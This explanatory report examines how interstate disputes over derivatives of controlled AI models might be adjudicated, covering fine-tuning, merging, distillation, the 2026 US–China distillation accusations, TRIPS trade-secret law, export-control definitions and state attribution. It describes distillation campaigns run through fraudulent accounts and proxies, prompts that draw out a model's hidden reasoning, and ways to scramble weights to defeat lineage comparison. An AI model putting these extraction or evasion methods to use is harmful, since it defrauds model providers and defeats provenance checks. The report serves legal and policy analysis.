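# Adjudicating interstate disputes over derivatives of controlled AI models

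## The kinds of derived model and the accusations made so far

A dispute over a derived AI model arises when one state accuses another, or a firm there, of building a model from a controlled one. A model is controlled if a law, licence or treaty bars certain transfers or uses of its weights or outputs. A derivative is a model that a developer makes from another by further training, merging or distillation. No international tribunal appears to have decided such a dispute. The closest example is between the United States and China and dates back to early 2025. American firms and officials say that Chinese developers trained their systems on the answers of American models, and by December 2026 the two governments had not agreed even on the facts.

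The restrictions are new and come from both governments and companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, described a de facto licensing regime in which US authorities use export controls to decide whether an American model is released to the public, to approved users only, or to nobody. He saw China moving toward a similar mechanism. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), said it does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security.

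### Routes from one model to another

A trained model consists of a file of learned numbers, called weights, and an architecture that specifies how a computer combines them. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without help from the people who trained it.

Fine-tuning is the simplest alteration. A firm takes the weights w₁ and continues training on its own data, which gives w₂ = w₁ + Δ. The change Δ is usually small relative to w₁, so an examiner who has both files can measure how closely the weights agree. Separately trained models start from different random numbers and end with weights that don't match position by position, so close agreement is hard to explain by chance. A firm that expects this comparison can make it harder by reordering the units inside the model, which scrambles the file without changing the model's answers, or by training for so long that Δ grows large.

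Merging combines the weights of two models. The simplest method is a weighted average, w₂ = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w′, with λ between 0 and 1. The two models must have the same architecture and, in practice, usually a common ancestor. Otherwise, the numbers at a given position have different functions in the two models, and their average is useless. The merged weights resemble each parent's weights roughly in proportion to that parent's share of the average.

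A developer can distill a model without having its weights. The developer sends questions to this "teacher" model, keeps the answers and trains a "student" model to produce the same ones. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, in which case comparing their weights turns up nothing. The remaining traces are similar outputs and the teacher's access logs. The two models may share turns of phrase and mistakes, and sometimes the student gives the teacher's name as its own. These similarities also have innocent explanations, since the web pages on which everybody trains now contain a great deal of chatbot text. The access logs, which the teacher's provider keeps, show which account asked what, when and from where.

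A single model can also be derived by more than one route. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Comparing weights would correctly trace the resulting model to Alibaba but would not reveal OpenAI's contribution.

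### A hypothetical case: M1 and M2

Suppose State A controls a model, M1, with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights). At 2 bytes per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A firm in State B then releases a model, M2, which State A calls a derivative of M1. The accusation could rest on any of three accounts of how M2 was made.

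*Stolen weights.* Somebody copied M1's weights out of State A, and the firm fine-tuned them to make M2. The best evidence is M2's weights. If the firm has published them, State A can compare them with M1's at home, although nobody else can check the result without access to M1, which State A will not want to give. If the firm only sells access to M2, the weights are on servers in State B.

*Distillation through false accounts.* The 2 terabytes never left State A. The firm opened thousands of accounts under invented names, collected M1's answers and trained M2 on them. M1's developer holds the logs and has a commercial stake in the outcome. The logs have to support two separate inferences, that the firm was behind the accounts and that M2 was trained on the answers.

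*A merge with a leaked copy.* M1's developer built it from M0, an open model the developer had already published. The firm in State B lawfully took M0 and trained its own version. Then an unknown person posted M1's weights online, and the firm averaged them into its model to produce M2. M2 resembles M1, but it would have done so to some degree without the leak, because both descend from M0. The examiner has to ask how much of the resemblance M0 can account for. State A's case is also harder to make because the firm may have had no part in the leak.

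### The dispute between the United States and China

The American accusations of 2026 concern distillation rather than stolen files. OpenAI had complained of distillation since early 2025, the year the Chinese developer DeepSeek first alarmed Washington. Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why, according to Anthropic, the pattern appears only when an analyst looks at many accounts together.

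Anthropic attributed the accounts to the firms using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published these descriptions and an approximation of one prompt, but not the logs.

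Anthropic was open about having an interest here beyond the loss of its own work. It supports US export controls on chips, and it argued in the same post that Chinese progress wrongly makes those controls look ineffective, because that progress depends in significant part on what the laboratories extracted from American models. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some critics accused Anthropic of encouraging tighter regulation of Chinese firms to protect its competitive position, and others called it hypocritical for a company whose industry trains on copyrighted material to object when someone trains on its outputs.

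The White House took up the complaint in an April memorandum, in which it treated industrial-scale distillation as an adversarial threat, promised to work with companies on defences and discussed holding foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026) recounted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in late June and called Alibaba's campaign the largest known.

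In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the US government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, a newly released model with strong coding abilities. The Indian Express reported that he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions and of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled items. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration does not object to small-scale or authorised distillation, but does object to industrial distillation that depends on fraudulent accounts, evasion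 or breach of an American company's terms. Neither outlet reported that the accusation was based on a lineage test, a technical comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, whose company stood to gain from a finding against Chinese rivals, said that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems.

Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture. A model with a new architecture can still be trained on another model's outputs, so the statement, as reported, does not settle whether Moonshot collected Claude's outputs. The firm has much to lose, because a listing could cut it off from American chips, software and cloud services.

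China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the allegations had no factual or legal grounds. It accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, meaning retaliation in general and not necessarily the legal device of that name. The ministry also claimed in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models in their own research and training, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li give no names or figures. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes one possible instance, citing a South China Morning Post report that the US firm Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The parallel with the US allegations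 is imperfect because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download them, and a US firm can collect their outputs without opening false accounts.

During the public exchange, officials of the two countries also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu, though this became known only in November, through a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. The last part rests on one unnamed US official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration commented. The talks may have taken place during the digital meetings of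 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, which were held in Chengdu from 16 to 29 July, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Ministers there adopted a statement that both countries joined. Either side could cite it, since it backs open-source AI and, as The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported, calls for respect for intellectual property rights.

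Some evidence does not depend on the American laboratories. At the start of August, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents in which military researchers described training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters's November investigation widened the search to more than 300 documents, including corporate disclosures and recruitment notices. Reuters has no evident stake in the dispute, and the researchers were describing their own work. These records show that the practice exists and is common in China, but they do not settle whether Moonshot used Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

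### The September advisory and Anthropic's larger count

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok "since at least late 2024", in violation of the American companies' terms of use and "likely with Chinese government awareness". Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists four firms from the advisory: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) adds MiniMax and StepFun, and says the agencies set out which US systems each firm had distilled and why.

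China's commerce ministry responded the next day, calling the claims groundless and distillation a "common practice" worldwide. It said it would talk with Washington but would retaliate against any action taken in the name of combating distillation. Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The two governments also gave different accounts of China's AI progress. Bessent told an audience in Dallas on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", while China's foreign ministry credited the country's AI to technological self-reliance.

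Two days after the advisory, Anthropic (2026) published a much larger count in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which named seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five.

| Developer (models) | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Anthropic's allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | over 151 million | A fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning, for use in training Qwen |
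| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | DeepSeek passed on requests from users of certain coding tools and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Zhipu fed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it for training |
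| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Xiaomi replayed its own users' sessions to Claude |

The five figures add up to about 190 million, but they cover periods of different lengths and count traffic rather than training examples. Some of Moonshot's exchanges served paying customers who thought they were talking to Kimi, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

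Anthropic's accusations against the other two laboratories show the uses and limits of access logs. Anthropic said SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a buyer wouldn't need an account, so the logs of those conversations would lead to the original users. But Anthropic said SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, which would leave a trace of the training itself in Anthropic's records. MiniMax allegedly ran a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic inferred the service's purpose partly because it offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models and none of MiniMax's own.

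The report also does not fully match the White House's July accusation, in which Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable 5 as the model that Moonshot distilled. Anthropic described the attributed campaigns as aimed at its Opus-class models, a different line, and its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus. It did say that one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos class, but the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have information that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed Washington's most specific claim.

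### The Shenzhen summit and the position in December

Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in late September on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due by November. On 12 October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic based this figure on what it called early evidence, and it sells the product in question.

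The two presidents met again for an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had spoken about AI, but neither government announced a result on distillation. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* found few concrete American gains and noted that Beijing's readout did not mention chip controls. The leaders' joint declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, is non-binding. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) summarizes it as covering AI governance in general terms and promising stronger intellectual property protection for the cultural and creative industries. The summary does not mention AI models in connection with that protection. Trump opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI in his remarks at the summit, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power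 politics eclipse talk* (2026).

The positions had barely changed by the beginning of December. VOA reported on 3 December that OpenAI had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and had linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, a stronger claim than Brockman was willing to make in July. Moonshot had not withdrawn its denial over Kimi K3. Zhipu had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, it is indirect evidence that the model depended on the outputs of American models, though the same source expected new US limits on computing power to delay it further.

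Those limits took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. They require licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not a company has distilled anything. The firms Washington added to the Entity List in November, Megaspeed and six affiliates, were listed for suspected chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

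## Naming the rule that was broken

In their September advisory, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of violating American companies' terms of use. That is an accusation of breach of contract, which does not give one state a claim against another. To demand a ruling or reparation, State A must name an obligation that State B owes it under international law.

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as customary law, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution, the step that treats a firm's conduct as the state's, is a separate question from breach. Whether there was a breach depends only on international law, so an act can be unlawful in domestic law without violating a treaty. A chamber of the International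 Court of Justice made this point in 1989 in the ELSI case between the United States and Italy.

An exporter who sends M1's weights abroad without a licence therefore breaks State A's law, and State A can prosecute. State B has broken no promise, because it never agreed to the export rule. Terms of service are even further removed from State B, since they bind only the developer and the account holder. Yet *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. Under that definition, a company could create or abolish the wrong by changing its terms.

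American law is unsettled too. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies advised Congress in May 2025 to criminalize intentional distillation that breaches terms of service. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Such a statute would help prosecutors but would not give the United States a claim against China.

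### Trade secrets under Article 39 of TRIPS

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, binds both the United States and China. Under Article 39, each member must enable holders of undisclosed information to prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A footnote lists breach of contract among the dishonest practices. The footnote also covers third parties who acquire the information when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that such a practice was involved. Terms of service can therefore matter to a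 TRIPS claim, but only if the information was secret.

M1's weights easily meet these conditions if the developer has kept them on guarded servers. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), similarly describes trained weights as "valuable intellectual property" in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), partly because the architecture and supporting code are often public or easier to reverse engineer.

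A firm's theft does not by itself put State B in breach. Article 39 obliges State B to give M1's developer a legal means of stopping the firm, so State A must show that no such means exists or that it does not work. China has a trade-secret statute, and it agreed in its 2020 trade deal with the United States to list electronic intrusion as a form of misappropriation. The United States would probably need to identify a case in which a Chinese court or agency had failed an American developer, and none of the public accusations includes one.

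The leaked copy is a harder case because once anyone can download M1, people in the field can readily get it, and State B can argue that it is no longer secret. State A would reply that the firm knew the file was stolen. The footnote supports that reply if the firm got the file while it was still secret, but does not clearly cover a firm that downloaded M1 after the file had been on public sites for weeks.

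### Whether answers sold to a customer can be secret

M1's developer sells answers to anyone who opens an account, and a customer can usually repeat them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have even assigned the outputs to the customer in their terms, while forbidding their use to build a competing model. That prohibition restricts how the customer may use an answer, but it doesn't make the answer secret.

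State A would do better to claim secrecy for the whole collection. Article 39 protects information that is secret "as a body", even if people know its components. Millions of answers, chosen to map what M1 can do, arguably reveal something that no ordinary customer has learned. IAPS thought that extraction in aggregate might meet the US statutory definition of a trade secret, but called this interpretation novel. Just Security also treats it as a "novel question", and therefore advises against relying first on a 2022 sanctions law that depends on trade-secret theft. Both pieces argue for tougher action against the Chinese laboratories, so their doubts carry weight.

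One American precedent helps State A. Compulife v. Newman (2020) concerned the automated collection of millions of insurance quotes from a public website for a competitor. Any visitor could get a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. The analogy is imperfect because each quote came out of the database, whereas M1's answers are not pieces of its weights.

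State B would answer that the firm only reverse engineered a product it had bought. US trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as improper, and China's Supreme People's Court takes a similar view when the firm obtained the product lawfully. Using false accounts undermines this defence because it means the firm lied to get the product. This is also why Just Security thinks the US statute on unauthorised access to computers may fit more directly than trade-secret law.

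Hidden reasoning has a stronger claim to secrecy than ordinary answers do. Some developers withhold the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, and Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting this material. A provider that withholds this text is trying to keep it secret, and a customer who tricks the model into revealing it takes something the provider was not selling.

### The argument that distillation is ordinary practice

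The Chinese commerce ministry's reply that distillation is common practice is legally relevant because Article 39 measures conduct against honest commercial practice. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, makes the argument at length. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced the technique in 2015. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley later built the Alpaca and Vicuna models with data from GPT models, and the Fudan article objects that only Chinese firms are accused of "theft" for doing the same. Anthropic described distillation as widely used and legitimate in the same post that accused three Chinese laboratories. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House also accepted that "legitimate" distillation is essential to the AI ecosystem.

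The Fudan University article also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere. Anysphere acknowledged building it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after developers found Kimi's internal name in Composer 2's responses. This example proves less than the article claims. Anysphere further trained weights that Moonshot had published, which is different from collecting the answers of a closed model whose owner has barred the collector.

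The examples establish that developers routinely train on other models' outputs, but not that they routinely invent thousands of customers to get those outputs, which is where Just Security draws the line. Common practice also cannot easily excuse a breach of contract, since the TRIPS footnote lists such a breach as a dishonest practice.

In copyright litigation against Anthropic, a California court similarly separated the use of material for training from how the developer acquired it. Fudan University recounts that the court held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let authors proceed with claims over pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. The case weakens Anthropic's moral position, but under the same distinction, a distiller that used false accounts is vulnerable to challenge over how it acquired its training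 material.

No international rule appears to prohibit distillation itself, and the Fudan article finds no clear precedent in domestic intellectual property law either. A claim would have to rest on the deception or on the extraction of something the provider kept hidden.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20's leaders endorsed a similar norm two months later. Both are political commitments, not treaties, so State A can protest a breach diplomatically but cannot base a legal claim on it.

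The understanding otherwise fits stolen weights well. It covers trade secrets and confidential business information. State A would have to show that State B's government took the weights or knowingly helped whoever did, but not that State B's courts had failed anyone.

Distillation fits the 2015 understanding less well. The two governments disagree about when collecting outputs becomes theft, as their officials found in Chengdu. In the September advisory, the American agencies also alleged only likely government awareness, not support, so even if the advisory is entirely correct, it does not describe a breach. The leak fits even less well unless a government was behind it and meant to help its own companies.

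### Sovereignty and non-intervention

Customary law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Copying M1's weights or buying its answers under a false name may harm State A, but neither forces State A to decide anything. The rule therefore covers none of the three variants.

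States disagree on whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach without coercion. The British government said in 2018 that it is not, but France said a year later that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches French sovereignty. On the French view, State B would break the rule if its own intelligence service entered servers in State A to copy M1.

Espionage complicates that claim. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial restatement by a group of experts, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. The experts looked for effects such as physical damage or loss of function, and M1 works as well after the copying as before. The United States also spies on foreign networks, which gives it reason not to press for a broad prohibition. State A's claim is even weaker in the case of distillation, because the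 firm's requests arrive through an interface that the developer opened to customers, and M1 responds to them as designed.

### How a treaty could define a derivative

No treaty in force controls model weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on dual-use goods, is not legally binding, and China does not take part. A future treaty, such as the superintelligence agreement some researchers have drafted, could supply the missing rule for all three variants. Its drafters would have to decide which descendants of a controlled model it covers, and BIS's January 2025 framework contains a detailed attempt to draw that line.

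The attempt appears under ECCN 4E091, an entry on the US list of export-controlled items. It covered the weights of any model that a developer had trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for some recipients in allied ones. BIS illustrated the count with the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Each item of data takes about 2N operations to run through the model and 4N to adjust the weights. If M1 uses all of its 1 trillion parameters on every token (a word or fragment of one), it reaches the threshold at

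D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³,

or about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS counted the original training and all later training together. A firm that steals M1 and fine-tunes it therefore starts with M1's 10²⁶ operations, and the resulting model, M2, falls under the control however little training the firm adds. An examiner would not need to decide how large the change Δ must be before M2 counts as a new model.

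The control did not apply to published weights, and it applied to a model derived from them only after substantial further training. If A is the number of added operations, the derived model stayed outside the control unless

A > max(2.5 × 10²⁵, 0.25T).

Here T is the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. In the merge example, M1 descends from the open model M0. If M1's developer added only 2 × 10²⁵ operations to M0, M1 was never a controlled model, and State A has no complaint under this rule.

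BIS also exempted every model trained with fewer than T operations, because it saw little point in guarding a closed model that is no better than a public one. T rises when anyone in any country publishes a better model. A firm could therefore release M1 itself from control by distilling it into a near equal and publishing the result. A treaty with the same exemption would need an exception for unlawful derivatives.

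For distillation, BIS looked at where the training data came from. If more than ten percent of M2's training operations used unpublished data that M1 had generated, M2's total included the operations M1 used to generate that data. Because M1's weights were also unpublished, the total also included the operations used to train M1, which would bring it to at least 10²⁶. Text that anyone can read on the web counts as published, so scraping pages of chatbot answers would not add another model's operations to a developer's total. The test did not consider how the developer got the data, so an authorised customer would have had the same result as a firm with thousands of false accounts.

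Ten percent is a high threshold. If M2 trained on 15 trillion tokens, M1 would have to supply more than 1.5 trillion. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would reach that figure only if each supplied about 10,000 tokens or if the firm trained on them repeatedly. Developers also use much smaller datasets late in training. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers' 10,750 examples would be far less than ten percent of a large model's training data.

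The definition had other gaps. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, which means that Claude graded answers and the grades guided training. It is unclear whether answers that DeepSeek's model wrote and Claude graded would count as data generated by Claude. BIS also had no specific rule for merging models, which takes almost no computing operations. A treaty could give a merged model the highest operation total among its parent models. The entry also did not specify whether weights that a thief had posted online counted as published. If they did, one leak would end the control for everybody.

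Even a perfect definition would not have made distillation an export offence. BIS placed no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces, so a foreign firm could collect M1's outputs without falling under 4E091. The ten percent test helped determine whether the finished model's weights needed a licence. A treaty meant to stop distillation would need a separate rule on collecting a model's outputs.

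### The withdrawal of the US weight control

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that Commerce had stopped enforcement without completing the rulemaking needed for a repeal, and that the framework remained legally in effect.

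The framework was still in effect when BIS issued its November rule on remote access to computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the framework's rescission among the new rule's provisions, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November. ECCN 4E091 was added to the regulations as part of the framework and was presumably removed with it. BIS's announcement (2026) concerned access to chips and servers and did not mention model weights. US authorities can still restrict particular models through the de facto licensing that MacCarthy described.

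For eighteen months, the United States had a control on model weights in its regulations but told its officials to ignore it. China could cite this in a dispute over a transfer made during that period, because a government that declined to enforce a restriction at home will struggle to argue that other states had to respect it.

### The three variants against each legal basis

| Legal basis | Stolen weights | Distillation through false accounts | Merge with a leaked copy |
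|---|---|---|---|
| State A's export rule or the developer's terms | No international obligation | No international obligation | No international obligation |
| TRIPS Article 39 | Applies if State B offers no effective remedy | Doubtful for ordinary answers, stronger for hidden reasoning; State B must also offer no effective remedy | Doubtful once the weights are public; State B must also offer no effective remedy |
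| 2015 US–China understanding (not binding) | Applies if the government took the weights or knowingly supported the theft | The parties disagree on what counts as theft; awareness is not support | No rule found, unless a government was behind the leak to help its companies |
| Non-intervention | No rule found: no coercion | No rule found: no coercion | No rule found: no coercion |
| Sovereignty in cyberspace | States disagree; at most covers a state's own intrusion | No rule found | No rule found for the merge itself |
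| Treaty on model weights | No rule found: none in force | No rule found: none in force | No rule found: none in force |

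## Linking a private firm's model to its state

International law binds State B, not the firm that built M2. Even if State A finds a rule against copying M1's weights or collecting its answers, it must still show that State B did the act or breached its own duty by letting it happen. This poses little difficulty under Article 39 of TRIPS, because State B's legislature and courts have the duty to provide a remedy. Attributing the firm's conduct to State B matters much more under the sovereignty rule, which concerns what governments themselves do.

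The default rule is unfavourable to State A. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the conduct of private persons "is not as such attributable to the State", even if they are nationals of that state or incorporated there. The Commission wanted to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise, a claimant has to show that the firm's conduct falls within one of the exceptions the Commission set out.

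### Public bodies and firms with public powers

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, from ministries and courts to local authorities. This applies even if the organ was acting commercially or has separate legal personality under domestic law. A state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that functions as one of its organs by denying it that status in domestic law. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even for officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers took a French national to their barracks and shot him after failing to extort money from him. A French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it.

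The work of the Chinese military researchers who trained systems on American models' outputs might meet this test. The armed forces are a state organ, so if the researchers belonged to them and trained the systems as part of their duties, China is responsible for any breach involved.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government to which the law has given some governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, where the state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. If State B's law put an AI firm in charge of licensing other developers' models, State B would be responsible for the firm's licensing decisions, but not for how it trained its own commercial model. The size of the state's shareholding does not determine whether Article 5 applies.

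### Instructions, direction and control

Most accusations against a private developer would depend on Article 8, which attributes a person's conduct to a state if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any of the three is enough, but it must relate to the wrongful conduct itself. For M2, that conduct is copying M1's weights or collecting M1's answers through false accounts. State B may greatly influence the rest of the firm's business without being responsible for either.

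The International Court of Justice set the standard in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force, and Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' violations of humanitarian law. The Court rejected that general claim despite what it called "heavy subsidies and other support". Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred.

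The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the contras. State A could make a similar argument if a future treaty forbade governments to support unlawful derivation. A grant from State B to the firm might then itself be a breach, and State A would not need to attribute the firm's conduct to State B.

A looser test comes from the Tadić case (1999), in which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal had to decide whether the conflict in Bosnia was international. Its Appeals Chamber thought the Nicaragua standard too demanding for organised armed groups and required only "overall control". Under this test, the state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as finance and equip it, but did not have to direct each operation.

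The International Court of Justice considered both tests in 2007, when Bosnia and Herzegovina sought to hold Serbia responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, recounted that the Court applied effective control, found no attribution and declined to use the Tadić test of overall control. The Court held that the tribunal in Tadić had not needed to rule on state responsibility, and that overall control stretched the link between a state and the wrong "almost to breaking point". Cassese, himself a Tadić judge, defended the looser test. The Court also found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not so completely dependent on Serbia that they amounted to one of its organs.

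State A would prefer the overall control test from Tadić. It could argue that a company, like an army, has a chain of command, so a government that supervises the company's plans can have overall control without approving each step. But Tadić concerned armed groups, and the International Court of Justice has rejected its test for state responsibility even for those groups. A claimant before that court would probably have to prove effective control of the collection or theft.

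### Subsidies, shares and official encouragement

State money is common in Chinese AI. Tobin, in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, reported that Beijing said in April 2025 it would allocate $8.5 billion to young AI start-ups. Deep Principle, a Hangzhou company that uses AI for chemical research, received $2.5 million from a city district, and a local official helped it find offices and housing for its staff. Such help can keep a company in business without giving the government any say in where the company gets its training data. It does not meet even the Tadić test, which requires more than finance and equipment.

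State ownership of a firm is also not enough to attribute the firm's conduct to the state. The International Law Commission cited a claim over property that Iran's state-owned oil company had seized. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because the claimant had no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to Iran where the state had used its control of the company to obtain a particular result. A government that owns the firm behind M2 would therefore be responsible if the directors it appointed pushed through the purchase of stolen weights, but not merely because it appointed them.

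Reuters found, in a report carried by NDTV, that Chinese policy documents promote distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The documents include a package that eight agencies issued in January 2026. Advice from a ministry to industry is itself an act of the state, as the Commission noted, so it needs no separate attribution. But recommending a widely used technique does not appear to breach any obligation.

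Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. If an official replied that a firm should open accounts under false names, the United States would have evidence of an instruction, but a reply that only restated the general policy would add little.

A firm may also carry out a lawful government order unlawfully. Suppose State B's ministry tells the firm to match M1's coding ability within a year, and the firm decides to do so by stealing M1. In the Commission's view, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that those people will carry them out unlawfully. State A would have to show that the theft was part of the assignment, for example because the ministry had specified M1's weights as the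 starting point.

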